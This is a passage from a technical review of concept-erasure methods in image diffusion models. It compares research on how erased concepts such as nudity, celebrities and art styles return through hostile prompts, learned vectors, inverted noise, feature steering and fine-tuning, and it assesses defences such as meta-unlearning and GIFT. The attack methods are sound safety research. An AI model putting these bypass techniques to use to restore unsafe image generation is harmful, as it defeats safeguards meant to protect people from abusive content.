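STEREO's erasure holds up less well when the edited model finishes images that the original model began. The classifier recognised the concept in 3.2% of these images when the original model ran the first tenth of the steps and in 21.2% when it ran the first fifth, compared with 78.0% when it ran every step. Resistance to hostile inputs therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to other probes. But part of the concept may already have been in the unfinished images, so the more steps the original model runs, the weaker the evidence about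 the edited one.

This problem is severe in the other visual test, in which the researchers hid a square in the middle of each picture and had the edited models fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the pictures, compared with 78% for the original model. Even gradient ascent reached 62%. But the square covered only about a fifth of each picture, and the classifier was given the whole image, so it could often have recognised the object from the unaltered part. A CLIP score for the square alone separates the methods better. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

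The extra-noise test adds no picture or new prompt that could supply the concept. But it gives the model more tries, because the researchers made 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If each image independently had UCE's 4.4% chance of success, 24 ordinary tries would succeed at least once 66% of the time. The rise to 21.9% is therefore weak evidence that the extra noise itself uncovered anything, though it does show that the edited model can draw the concept from its ordinary prompt.

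The substitutes mostly followed the predictions. As erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors moved the images steadily towards one consistent replacement, while ESD's images changed abruptly and then varied. Lu and colleagues warn that this test can mislead, because a method that only avoids a concept can also have a consistent replacement. UCE, for example, lets the developer choose the replacement.

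The published version also steers the denoising with a classifier trained to recognise the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept in models that had withstood other probes, and they conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. That conclusion is fair for UCE and ESD, but the study tested only one model and did not cover nudity or violence.

### Giving the model the picture

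Services that edit photographs or learn a customer's face accept inputs other than text prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether erasure still works with these inputs. The study erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against hostile prompts. An object detector checked the generated pictures for these classes and found the requested object in 96.1% of those from the untuned model.

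For the last two rows of the table, the researchers used a picture of the concept to calculate the starting noise that would lead to it. They then gave the edited model that noise with an empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Hostile prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned vector, fitted on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
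| Learned vector, fitted on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise, calculated with the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise, calculated with the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training against hostile prompts protected well against prompt attacks and partly against learned vectors, but gave almost no protection against attacks on the starting noise. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the match between text and images instead of fully erasing concepts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test and similarly concludes that information about the erased concept persists in the model.

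The last row doesn't support that conclusion on its own. In simplified notation, calculating the starting noise adds the network's prediction ε̂ at each step:

noisier latent = A · latent + B · ε̂

Making the picture again undoes each step:

latent = (noisier latent − B · ε̂) / A

A and B are fixed numbers. If the network makes the same prediction in both directions, the prediction cancels and the original picture comes back, regardless of what the network has learned. In practice the two predictions differ slightly, so errors build up, but a smooth enough network could still return a picture of something it was never trained on.

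Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that, with enough optimisation of the starting noise, even a network with random weights could reproduce the target picture. Such a network has learned nothing, so the picture must have come from the optimised noise.

Xiang and colleagues responded by ruling out paths on which the latents were much smaller than real noisy images would be at the same stage. This suppressed the false recoveries from random networks, but erased concepts still came back in models edited with twelve different methods, which makes the result more convincing than the earlier ones. However, a random network is a weak control, because an edited model can still draw houses, towers and windows, and a model trained on those but not on churches might also reproduce a church from suitable noise.

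The row above it in the table is more informative because the original model calculated the noise and the edited model made the picture from it. The predictions now cancel only if the two networks agree. The concept appeared in 95.2% of pictures with UCE and 57.3% with ESD, probably because UCE leaves the model almost unchanged when the prompt is empty, as expected if it works by avoidance. However, Weng and colleagues note that the calculated noise itself preserves information about the concept, so this isn't a clean test either.

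Their remedy finds the part of the latent that belongs to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise partway through image generation. In the hardest test, this cut the share of pictures showing the concept from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. These drops also suggest that the latent was carrying much of the concept. Because the remedy runs while the model makes an image, someone with a private copy could leave it out.

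### Restoring the model's internal signals

A probe can also act directly on the signals inside the network instead of on the inputs. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model. They compared prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", to find features that responded to the concept before erasure and less afterwards. They then added the original model's typical values for about 30 of those features to the edited model's signals. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

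The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. It excluded 11 of the 78 combinations for having too few images suited to the test, mostly because the edited model still drew the concept. The researchers counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They tried two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. One rule recovered the concept in 22 of the remaining 67 combinations, the other in 37, and at least one of the two in 40.

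Recovery succeeded for 21 of 23 combinations involving objects and all five involving nudity, but for only 5 of 19 involving art styles and 9 of 20 involving copyrighted characters or logos. ESD-u, which leaves cross-attention unchanged, had no recoveries under the first rule and five under the second. Lu and colleagues also found ESD-u harder to reverse than ESD-x.

The 40 recoveries are exploratory, because Shi and colleagues reused test scenes and let some test results influence their choices. They therefore ran a fresh test with everything fixed in advance, using the concept "cat" erased with UCE. Cats had come back in 76% of images in the exploratory run. In the fresh test, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%), against none of 48 with random features. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is below the team's 20-point threshold. A pilot test with a breed of dog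 on FLUX.1 [schnell], a newer model, gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, which could easily be chance.

The detector also counted some pictures as successes that showed cat fur without a cat, and others in which a bicycle's frame filled the picture and replaced its rider. Human raters judged that 10 of 20 sampled cat images showed the cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

In this test too, the added values contained the concept. They came from the original model's response to cats, and such values could produce a concept even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Features for the wrong concept recovered the target only 4% of the time on average, so an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough. The test shows that the edited model responds to a specific signal for "cat" when someone supplies one, but not that it could still produce that signal itself. Shi and colleagues say that how much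 information remains after erasure is unresolved.

A failed probe doesn't settle the question either. After ESD-u erased Monet's style, the selected features never brought it back, and neither did two stronger attacks, one with searched prompts and one with learned vectors. A simpler signal, the average difference between the original model's responses to paired prompts, restored the style in 88% of images, though mostly as brushwork without the composition. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that erasing a concept through many varied prompts, instead of one keyword, removes it "more fundamentally", and supports this with three recovery attacks that did worse than before. The method may well be an improvement, but these results can't establish removal, because a different attack might still recover the concept.

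### Changing only the starting noise

The most direct evidence that edited models keep a concept comes from Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026). In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, they started images from new random noise, without using hostile prompts or optimising the noise. Nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images still contained the supposedly erased concept.

They also selected prompts that had given a clean image with the benchmark's fixed starting noise. When they changed only the noise, the concept returned in up to 55% of images, depending on the erasure method. They call this "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that a model that passes a benchmark with one fixed seed (the number that determines the noise) can still be unsafe with others.

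Part of this follows from chance. If every prompt had a 25% risk of producing an unwanted image, about three quarters of the prompts would pass a test with one image each, but a second image from any of them would carry the same risk. A single clean image is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Someone would need to generate only 11 images from a prompt for a 95% chance of getting the concept.

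Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the way erasure methods train the model. Only certain starting noise produces the concept, especially once the erasure has begun to work. Most random draws miss that noise, so many training updates do little to erase the concept. The researchers use a classifier to give more weight to noise that still produces it, which cut failures by 61% on average across four methods. A cut of that size would lower a 25% failure rate to about 10% and raise the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of producing the concept at least once to 29.

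In this test, the edited models could still generate the supposedly erased concept. Random noise can't have supplied it, and the prompts were no more explicit than those the methods should already handle. The methods that failed therefore hadn't removed the concept, though the result doesn't show how much of the original ability the models kept.

### How much the help can carry

The other probes can be judged partly by how much information they could give the model. A hostile phrase of five tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text encoder's vocabulary of about 49,000 holds about 10 bytes, too little to describe what a church looks like. A learned vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, or about 1.5 kilobytes at two bytes each. The starting noise for a 512 by 512 picture has 16,384 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes, which is enough to store a small photograph.

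Recovery through a short phrase is fairly good evidence that the model still has the concept, or at least the parts to build it from. In Lu and colleagues' test, prompts found by search recovered the concept 26.8% of the time from a model edited with UCE and 3.7% of the time from one edited with STEREO. Recovery through calculated noise is much weaker evidence, since the noise itself could contain the whole picture.

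Learned vectors are the hardest case. Developers of personalisation tools invented them to teach a model new subjects from a few photographs, such as a customer's own dog, so a vector might also teach an edited model to draw churches again. But the same procedure scored 71.2% on the model edited with UCE and only 0.6% on the one edited with gradient ascent, so the vector can't explain the whole result. The difference could come from knowledge of churches still stored in the model, or from a general ability to use new vectors, which harsher methods may have damaged.

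### The missing control

A model that never learned the concept would separate these explanations. This is the retrained model that *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* treats as the ground truth. Researchers could give the same help to the original, the edited and the never-taught model, and calculate

(R_edited − R_never) / (R_original − R_never)

where R is the share of images in which the concept appears. A result of 1 would mean that the edit had only hidden the concept, and 0 would mean that the edited model was no easier to restore than one that had never seen it.

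UCE scores 71% with learned vectors, and the original model might score 80% with the same kind of help. If the never-taught model scores 5%, the formula gives 0.88, and UCE has hidden nearly all of the concept rather than removing it. If the never-taught model scores 65%, the formula gives 0.4, and most of the apparent recovery comes from the vector. None of these studies reports the never-taught model's score, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

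The controls so far rule out two simpler explanations. *TINA+* uses a random network to test whether any network would reproduce the picture, and Shi and colleagues' audit uses random features to test whether any disturbance would revive the concept. Neither tests whether a competent model without the concept would produce the same result.

A team could afford to train two models as small as those of Creţu and colleagues, one with and one without pictures of golf balls, then erase golf balls from the first and probe both. A cheaper control would be to fit a learned vector to something invented after the original model's release, such as a new cartoon character. If the vector made an unedited model draw the character as readily as learned vectors make a model edited to erase churches draw them, learned vectors would be poor evidence of stored knowledge. The comparison would be rough, because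 a cartoon character may be easier or harder to introduce than a church.

The answer also affects how much erasure could improve. If learned vectors could make a model that had never seen churches produce them just as easily, UCE would already match perfect filtering against that attack. Further tuning could then improve on UCE only by making the model worse at learning new things in general, which many users would consider damage. If the attack worked less well on the model that had never seen churches, better erasure could bring tuned models closer to that level of resistance.

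Another way to test whether an erased concept remains in a model is to fine-tune the model on images that don't contain it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images can bring erased concepts back. If the images really are unrelated, they can't have taught the model the concept, so the model must have retained it.

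## Does the safety survive later fine-tuning?

People often keep training an image model after its developer releases it. A game studio might train it to draw in a house style, or a shop might train it to depict a new line of shoes. This is called benign fine-tuning when the data is harmless and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. Other people fine-tune a model to restore an erased concept.

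Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, then trained each edited model separately on harmless and harmful pictures. The harmful pictures came from several prompts in one test and from a single prompt in another. The table shows the share of images with nudity when the models received sexual prompts from I2P. For the untuned model, the share was 97.2%.

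| Method | Before further training | 300 steps on harmless pictures | 300 steps on harmful pictures (several prompts) | 300 steps on harmful pictures (one prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u (η = 1) | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 53.5% |
| ESD, all weights (η = 3) | 6.3% | 14.8% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% | 57.7% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

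SDD, which is new here, trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

Fine-tuning on harmful images weakened safety far more than fine-tuning on harmless ones, but nudity also rose in every model trained on harmless images. The percentages fit a set of 142 prompts, so RECE's rise on harmless data is about four images and could be chance. SDD's rise is 24 images, which is much less likely to be chance. Harmful data weakened even RECE a lot. If each image is an independent try, a user would have needed about 60 tries for a 95% chance of getting nudity before the extra training, and only 12 after it.

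### The return of erased celebrities

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested harmless training more broadly. They used seven methods to erase four kinds of content from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, objects (cars, ships and birds) and unsafe images (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned the edited models on random concepts from the same domain. For example, after erasing the 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities.

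Each cell shows how often the unwanted content appeared before and after that training.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
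| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After fine-tuning on pictures of people other than the erased celebrities, ESD's celebrity score was close to the 96.5% reported in the MACE paper for the untuned model. Because the pictures didn't show the erased celebrities, this is better evidence than most of the probes provide that ESD hides concepts rather than removing them.

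Later fine-tuning barely changed UCE's results on any task. On unsafe content, though, 64.9% of its images were already unsafe before that training, so there was little safety to lose. Its stability on the other tasks doesn't show that UCE removes concepts, because learned vectors often brought them back in Lu and colleagues' test.

After UCE, fine-tuning with LoRA brought back none of the erased concepts, and training the whole network brought back very little. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE lasts because it maps an erased name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". UCE may also last because it does less damage to neighbouring concepts. If an edit has made a model worse at drawing other celebrities, training on their pictures will repair that damage, and the repair may partly reverse the edit.

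After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 steps of fine-tuning on a set of 250 images were enough to cause some resurgence. With ESD, resurgence also grew as more concepts were erased, though the researchers saw no such pattern with the other six methods.

Erased concepts sometimes returned in images generated from prompts that didn't mention them. In one example, a prompt for an airplane produced a car, although cars had been erased from the model and airplanes had not. Suriyakumar and colleagues found this with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE on at least one of their object tasks. Testing only with prompts that name the erased concepts would miss it.

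### Why harmless training can undo an edit

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, which predicts the noise as Wz, where W is a single matrix and z is the noisy input. As before, z mixes picture and noise in the proportions α and σ, here with α² + σ² = 1.

Suppose the erased concept occupies a certain set of directions, C, and the erasure worked perfectly, so that Wz has no component in C. New training pushes the weights along a set of directions of its own, S. Let g be the cosine of the angle between C and whichever direction in S lies furthest from it. If g is 0, that direction is at right angles to C, and if g is 1, all of S lies inside C. The analysis shows that the push inside C is at least

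2σg

and that the resulting change to the weights inside C is at least

2σg / (α²λ + σ²)

where λ is the largest variance of the new pictures along any direction in C.

The second formula shows how a slight overlap can have a large effect. With α² = 0.9, σ² = 0.1 and g = 0.1, the push is at least 0.063. If the new pictures vary a lot in the erased directions (λ = 5), the weights there move by at least 0.014. If the pictures hardly vary in those directions (λ = 0.1), the minimum is 0.33, or 24 times as much. Pictures that contain almost nothing of the concept do little to constrain those weights, so a weak push can move them far.

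Suriyakumar and colleagues' formulas don't quite establish their conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two sets of directions overlap at all. Because g depends on the direction furthest from C, a single new direction at right angles to C makes g, and therefore the guaranteed minimum, zero. The formulas also measure how far the weights move in the erased subspace, not whether they move back towards drawing the concept. The researchers acknowledge that real diffusion models are not linear.

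Still, the idea of overlap fits what happens in real models. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, researchers first used ESD to suppress nudity, storing the edit as a LoRA add-on. They then trained a second add-on on one of three sets of cartoon pictures, none of which contained overt nudity. One set showed Pokémon and another showed characters from the series Naruto. They chose the third, from the anime site Danbooru, because its pictures sit near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The share of generated images with exposed body parts rose from 4.5% to 12.0% with Pokémon, 14.0% with Naruto and 25.3% with Danbooru.

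The model probably didn't learn nudity from the cartoons themselves, because only the models with safety tuning got worse. When the researchers trained the original Stable Diffusion on the same three sets, its nudity rate fell slightly, from 56.5% to an average of 50.8%.

The timing also points to the safety tuning as the cause, since nudity came back early in training, before the images had taken on much of the cartoon style. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a safety-tuned model on five photos of sneakers and moved the resulting add-on to the original model. With this add-on, 62% of the original model's images were harmful, compared with 32% for an add-on trained on the original model itself. The first add-on had apparently learned to counteract the safety tuning as well as to draw sneakers.

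Later fine-tuning can have similar effects on models whose developers haven't published their tuning methods. FLUX.1 [dev] drew artists' signatures in only 3% of images, even when prompts mentioned them. After 2,000 steps of training on Pokémon pictures without signatures, it drew them in 25%.

### The SPQR benchmark

Alam and colleagues released the SPQR benchmark in November 2025 and have since revised it. It combines scores for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness into one number. For the main robustness test, they applied 11 safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then retrained the whole denoising network on about 5,000 captioned photos of everyday scenes. Other versions of the test used captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, or a mixture of artworks and medical images.

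The robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in the share of harmful images, in percentage points. If the share doesn't change, Δ is 0 and the score is 0.5. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the model produced fewer harmful images after fine-tuning than before.

The table gives scores for seven of the methods. The last column gives scores for the same models as the first column, but tested with hostile prompts.

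| Method | Everyday photos | Non-English captions | Art and medical images | Everyday photos, LoRA only | Everyday photos, hostile test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.980 | 0.727 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.384 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.587 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 0.950 | 0.020 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.726 |
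| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.923 | 0.527 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.087 | 0.011 |

These scores make small changes look large. RECE's 0.980 corresponds to a fall of about 3.9 percentage points in the share of harmful images, STEREO's 0.383 to a rise of about 0.5 and AdvUnlearn's 0.159 to a rise of about 1.7. In a test with 1,000 images before fine-tuning and 1,000 after, a rise of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance if about a tenth of the images were harmful. The classifiers are also too inaccurate to settle such small differences. On 250 human-labelled images, they wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

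Large failures, however, get almost the same score. A rise of 5 points gives 0.007, and a rise of 50 points gives practically zero.

A high score also isn't necessarily due to the safety method. Training on everyday photos may make a model more likely to generate everyday scenes, much as the cartoons slightly reduced nudity in the original Stable Diffusion. Giving the untuned model the same training would show how much of RECE's 3.9-point improvement came from the photos, but SPQR's tables don't include that control.

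The published figures contain two inconsistencies. The text gives RECE an overall score of 0.608 after general fine-tuning, while the table gives 0.956. The table must be right, because 0.956 is the harmonic mean of RECE's four component scores. The second inconsistency is harder to resolve. MACE's safety score implies that only 0.4% of its images were harmful before fine-tuning, but its robustness score implies that this share then fell by 0.65 percentage points, which is impossible. The two scores presumably come from different prompts, so combining them wouldn't show how safe a model was after fine-tuning.

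The broad pattern holds across newer models. After training on everyday photos, UCE scored 0.861 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.850 on Stable Diffusion 3, while ESD scored 0.603 and 0.559. With non-English captions, ESD scored about 0.3 on both models and UCE about 0.6. AdvUnlearn scored 0.179 on Stable Diffusion XL, almost as low as its score on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For most methods, LoRA did less harm than retraining the whole network. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a LoRA can move the weights in only a small number of directions. Larger LoRAs, which can move them in more directions, did more harm. *Safety Alignment Backfires* reports that the effect also depended on how ESD was applied. When ESD had changed the full network, training a LoRA on Pokémon pictures barely changed the share of unsafe images (9.2% before and 8.9% after). When ESD was itself a LoRA, the share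 rose from 3.9% to 20.0%.

Whether ESD appears to survive fine-tuning depends on the test. Suriyakumar and colleagues found a large rise in unsafe content after harmless fine-tuning, while SPQR's main test found a slight fall. The two teams used different training pictures, test prompts and classifiers. SPQR's hostile prompts also exposed a weakness that its ordinary prompts had missed, with ESD's score dropping from 0.684 to 0.020. A developer who checked a fine-tuned model only with ordinary prompts could easily conclude that ESD's protection had survived.

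Quality checks wouldn't alert a customer to the loss of safety. In SPQR's tests, fine-tuning improved FID for all 11 methods and left the CLIP score the same or better.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can at least repeat the safety tuning afterwards. In a small trial, this restored 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for an older method called Forget-Me-Not.

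### Bringing back Van Gogh on purpose

An experiment that deliberately tried to restore an erased style produced a very different ranking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods. They then trained a LoRA add-on for each edited model on Van Gogh-style pictures that the original model had made, using one picture per step for 100 steps.

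AdvUnlearn held up best by a wide margin. The share of its images in which a classifier found no trace of the style fell from 92% before the extra training to 72.5% afterwards. ESD started at 90% and UCE at 43.5%, and both ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. SPM and ConceptPrune, the other two existing methods tested, ended in the same range.

The researchers' own method, CeFlune, fell from 99% to 0% once training could add new weights. Yet in the same paper, across five attacks that did not change the weights, attackers had a lower average success rate against CeFlune than against eight other methods.

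AdvUnlearn, which is near the bottom of SPQR's ranking, came first in Li and colleagues' test, while UCE, which is near the top of SPQR's ranking, lost nearly all of its erasure. The results differ partly because the two studies use different measures. SPQR scores the change in harmful images, and under its formula AdvUnlearn's loss of 19.5 points would count as a complete failure, as would the larger losses of every other method in the test. AdvUnlearn looks good in Li and colleagues' results because they report how much erasure was left.

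The training also differed. SPQR's full fine-tuning went through 5,000 harmless photos 10 to 20 times, for a total of 50,000 to 100,000 training pictures, counting repeats. Li and colleagues used 100, but each showed the concept the model was supposed to have lost. UCE may withstand a great deal of training on other subjects because that training doesn't teach the model a new response to the erased name, whereas training on pictures captioned with the concept does.

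Li and colleagues don't explain AdvUnlearn's lead, but it may arise because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while the LoRA add-on changed only the denoising network. If the tuned encoder turns "Van Gogh" into a vector much like those for other painters, the denoising network gets little information about when to use the style. SPQR's longer training would give the network more time to adjust to the altered encoder. FID improved by 57 points during that training, so the network was changing substantially. This explanation is only a guess, and Li and colleagues tested deliberate restoration with just one style on one model. AdvUnlearn would also offer little protection against someone who put the original text encoder back.

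SPQR's test of fine-tuning on everyday photos is more relevant to a company worried about losing safety by accident. A developer about to publish weights has more reason to worry about people deliberately restoring the model's ability to make unsafe images. When Gao, Li and their colleagues tested this, every method lost much of its safety within a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

### A safety add-on that comes off during training

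The simplest defence follows from the sneaker experiment. If fine-tuning learns to counteract safety tuning that is present, the developer can take the safety tuning out first. *Safety Alignment Backfires* proposes storing it as a separate LoRA add-on, detaching it while the model learns a new subject, and reattaching it afterwards:

final weights = original weights + safety add-on + new add-on

Detachable LoRA training worked well with harmless data. Before any fine-tuning, the ESD model produced exposed body parts in 4.5% of images. Averaged over the three sets of cartoons, this rose to 17.1% after ordinary LoRA training, but only to 6.1% with the detachable version. For the SDD model, the rate rose from 3.7% to 29.1% with ordinary training and fell to 1.8% with the detachable version.

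ESD was less effective to begin with on a wider range of harmful prompts. The Q16 classifier flagged 41.4% of its images before fine-tuning, 66.6% after ordinary LoRA training and 48.7% with the detachable add-on.

The main experiments did not include an adversary who knew about the defence, and such a person could easily bypass it. The method depends on whoever trains the model putting the safety add-on back, and leaving it off returns the original model. It therefore suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights private, but it offers almost nothing to a developer who publishes the parts separately.

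### Making the concept harder to relearn

Gao and colleagues designed meta-unlearning to keep working even when someone fine-tunes the model with hostile intent. During safety tuning, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make it less effective.

Let F be the model's error on pictures of the erased concept and R its error on harmless pictures. Someone who wants the concept back will change the weights in the direction that lowers F, which is −∇F. After a small step of size τ, the two errors change by roughly

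change in F ≈ −τ‖∇F‖²

change in R ≈ −τ ∇F · ∇R

The developer wants F to stay high and R to rise, so that relearning the concept damages the rest of the model. Meta-unlearning therefore adds this quantity to the usual erasure training and makes it as small as possible:

−F + τ‖∇F‖² + τζ ∇F · ∇R

The first term keeps the model bad at generating the concept. The second shrinks the gradient, so each step of harmful training has less effect. The third, with strength ζ, pushes the two gradients in opposing directions. For example, if ∇F · ∇R is −2 and τ is 0.01, one training step towards nudity raises the error on harmless pictures by about 0.02. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction, and they apply it to related concepts such as "woman" and "skin" that would otherwise help the model relearn nudity.

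The table shows the results for three methods, again as the share of images with nudity after 300 steps.

| Method | Harmless pictures: standard erasure | Harmless pictures: meta-unlearning | Harmful pictures (one prompt): standard erasure | Harmful pictures (one prompt): meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u (η = 1) | 14.8% | 4.2% | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| UCE | 26.8% | 4.2% | 57.7% | 43.0% |
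| RECE | 7.7% | 5.6% | 22.5% | 15.5% |

Meta-unlearning greatly reduces the accidental return of nudity after fine-tuning, and it lowers image quality only slightly. FID worsened from 17.6 to 19.2 for UCE and from 17.5 to 18.2 for RECE. When someone deliberately trains the model to produce nudity, meta-unlearning slows its return but doesn't stop it. For RECE, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of getting a nude image rises from about 12 to 18, which would hardly hinder someone with a private copy of the model.

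Self-destruction also seems to be temporary. Early in harmful fine-tuning, one of the models produced nothing recognisably human when prompted for a picture of a woman. Within 12 steps its pictures of women had improved, though they were still poor.

Gao and colleagues used standard training in their main fine-tuning tests, rather than training chosen to defeat the defence by an adversary who knew about it. They did test one model against a search for hostile prompts, which succeeded 62.7% of the time against RECE with meta-unlearning and 64.8% against RECE alone. This is no real difference, but meta-unlearning was not meant to protect against such prompts.

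Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, try to destroy more of what the model knows. They argue that a model can give the wrong output while its inner layers still hold useful information about the concept, and that fine-tuning can quickly recover it. For pictures of the unwanted concept, GIFT therefore minimises

−‖ε − ε̂(z, c)‖² + β · Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − nⱼ‖²

The first term makes the noise prediction as wrong as possible. In the second, hⱼ is the signal inside layer j and nⱼ is random noise with the same mean and variance, so training pushes the signal in every layer toward noise. GIFT alternates these steps with ordinary training on harmless pictures to preserve the model's other abilities.

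Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with objects, art styles and explicit images, using separate pictures for the defence and the later training. The model treated with ESD had regained Van Gogh's style by step 100 of that training, while the model treated with GIFT did not produce it until about step 600. Even then, the GIFT model mostly copied the training pictures regardless of the prompt, so a request for a cat in Van Gogh's style produced a Van Gogh-like picture with no cat.

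A model protected with IMMA, an earlier method, kept producing noise throughout that test, but it also became much worse at learning harmless subjects. GIFT preserved more of that ability. For explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues support their claim with sample pictures, which show noise or failed images after harmful training. The samples are encouraging, but they don't show how often harmful training would succeed.

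Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT mostly against DreamBooth, which teaches a model a subject from a few pictures. They also trained a LoRA add-on without changing the defence, and GIFT blocked that too. This is a useful check because IMMA needs separate preparation for each training method, but the test still didn't include any attempt to work around GIFT. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated techniques might get past it.

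So far, the method handles only one concept at a time. It also needs pictures of that concept, so for child sexual abuse material it faces the same legal obstacle as VisualErase and DUO.

ResAlign, a 2025 method from another group, also aims to keep a model safe through later fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues cite it but did not include it in SPQR, so the benchmark does not independently test how well its protection lasts or whether it would withstand an attacker who knew how the method worked.

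These defences are still far from meeting Creţu and colleagues' standard for open weights, which is that adapting a model should take about as much work as training a new one. GIFT delays the return of Van Gogh's style from step 100 to step 600, but 500 extra steps on a few pictures is still a tiny fraction of the work of training Stable Diffusion.

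## What happens when the weights are published and copied?

A company that runs its own image model can keep working on safety after launch. According to OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, the company monitors its services for attempts to make abusive images and checks files against fingerprints of known ones. If someone finds a prompt that defeats the tuning, such a company can block the prompt, retrain the model and replace the old version for everyone at once.

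Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over how people run the model. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the developer can't recall copies of the old one. People who run a private copy can leave out the filters that came with it. They can also lose some of the safety tuning by accident, because fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose can bring back content that the safety tuning had suppressed.

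Add-ons such as LoRA files spread separately from the models they modify. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warns in *Harm without limits* (2026) that these files are hard to remove from circulation because they are small, easy to pass on and usable offline. A picture on a website is much easier to remove because a notice can be sent to the service hosting it, but no notice can reach a file on a private computer. In 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) sent online services more than 172,000 notices about images and other content, and the average image or video came down in 2.6 days, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

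### A safer model and a safer world

Older models also stay available, so a new model can be much safer than its predecessors without making unsafe images any harder to get. By Creţu and colleagues' measure, an adversary needs a time of t₁ + t₂ × Q to adapt a model and then make and check Q images. Someone who can choose between models will pick the cheapest, so the cost that matters is

min over all available models of (t₁ + t₂ × Q)

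Suppose an old, untuned model produces an unwanted image in 20% of tries and a new, tuned one in 0.1%. At five seconds per image, a user who wants a 95% chance of getting such an image needs 70 seconds with the old model and just over four hours with the new one. The new model is about 200 times safer by this measure, but as long as people can still download the old one, they need only 70 seconds. A single careless release can shorten that time permanently.

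This calculation treats all images as equally good, so it can understate the benefit of tuning the new model. If only the new model can make convincing photographs, tuning it makes convincing unsafe photographs harder to produce, at least until someone fine-tunes it to remove the safeguards or another company publishes an equally capable model without them. Tuning an open model therefore does the most good when that model is more capable than other open models, or when their developers tune theirs too.

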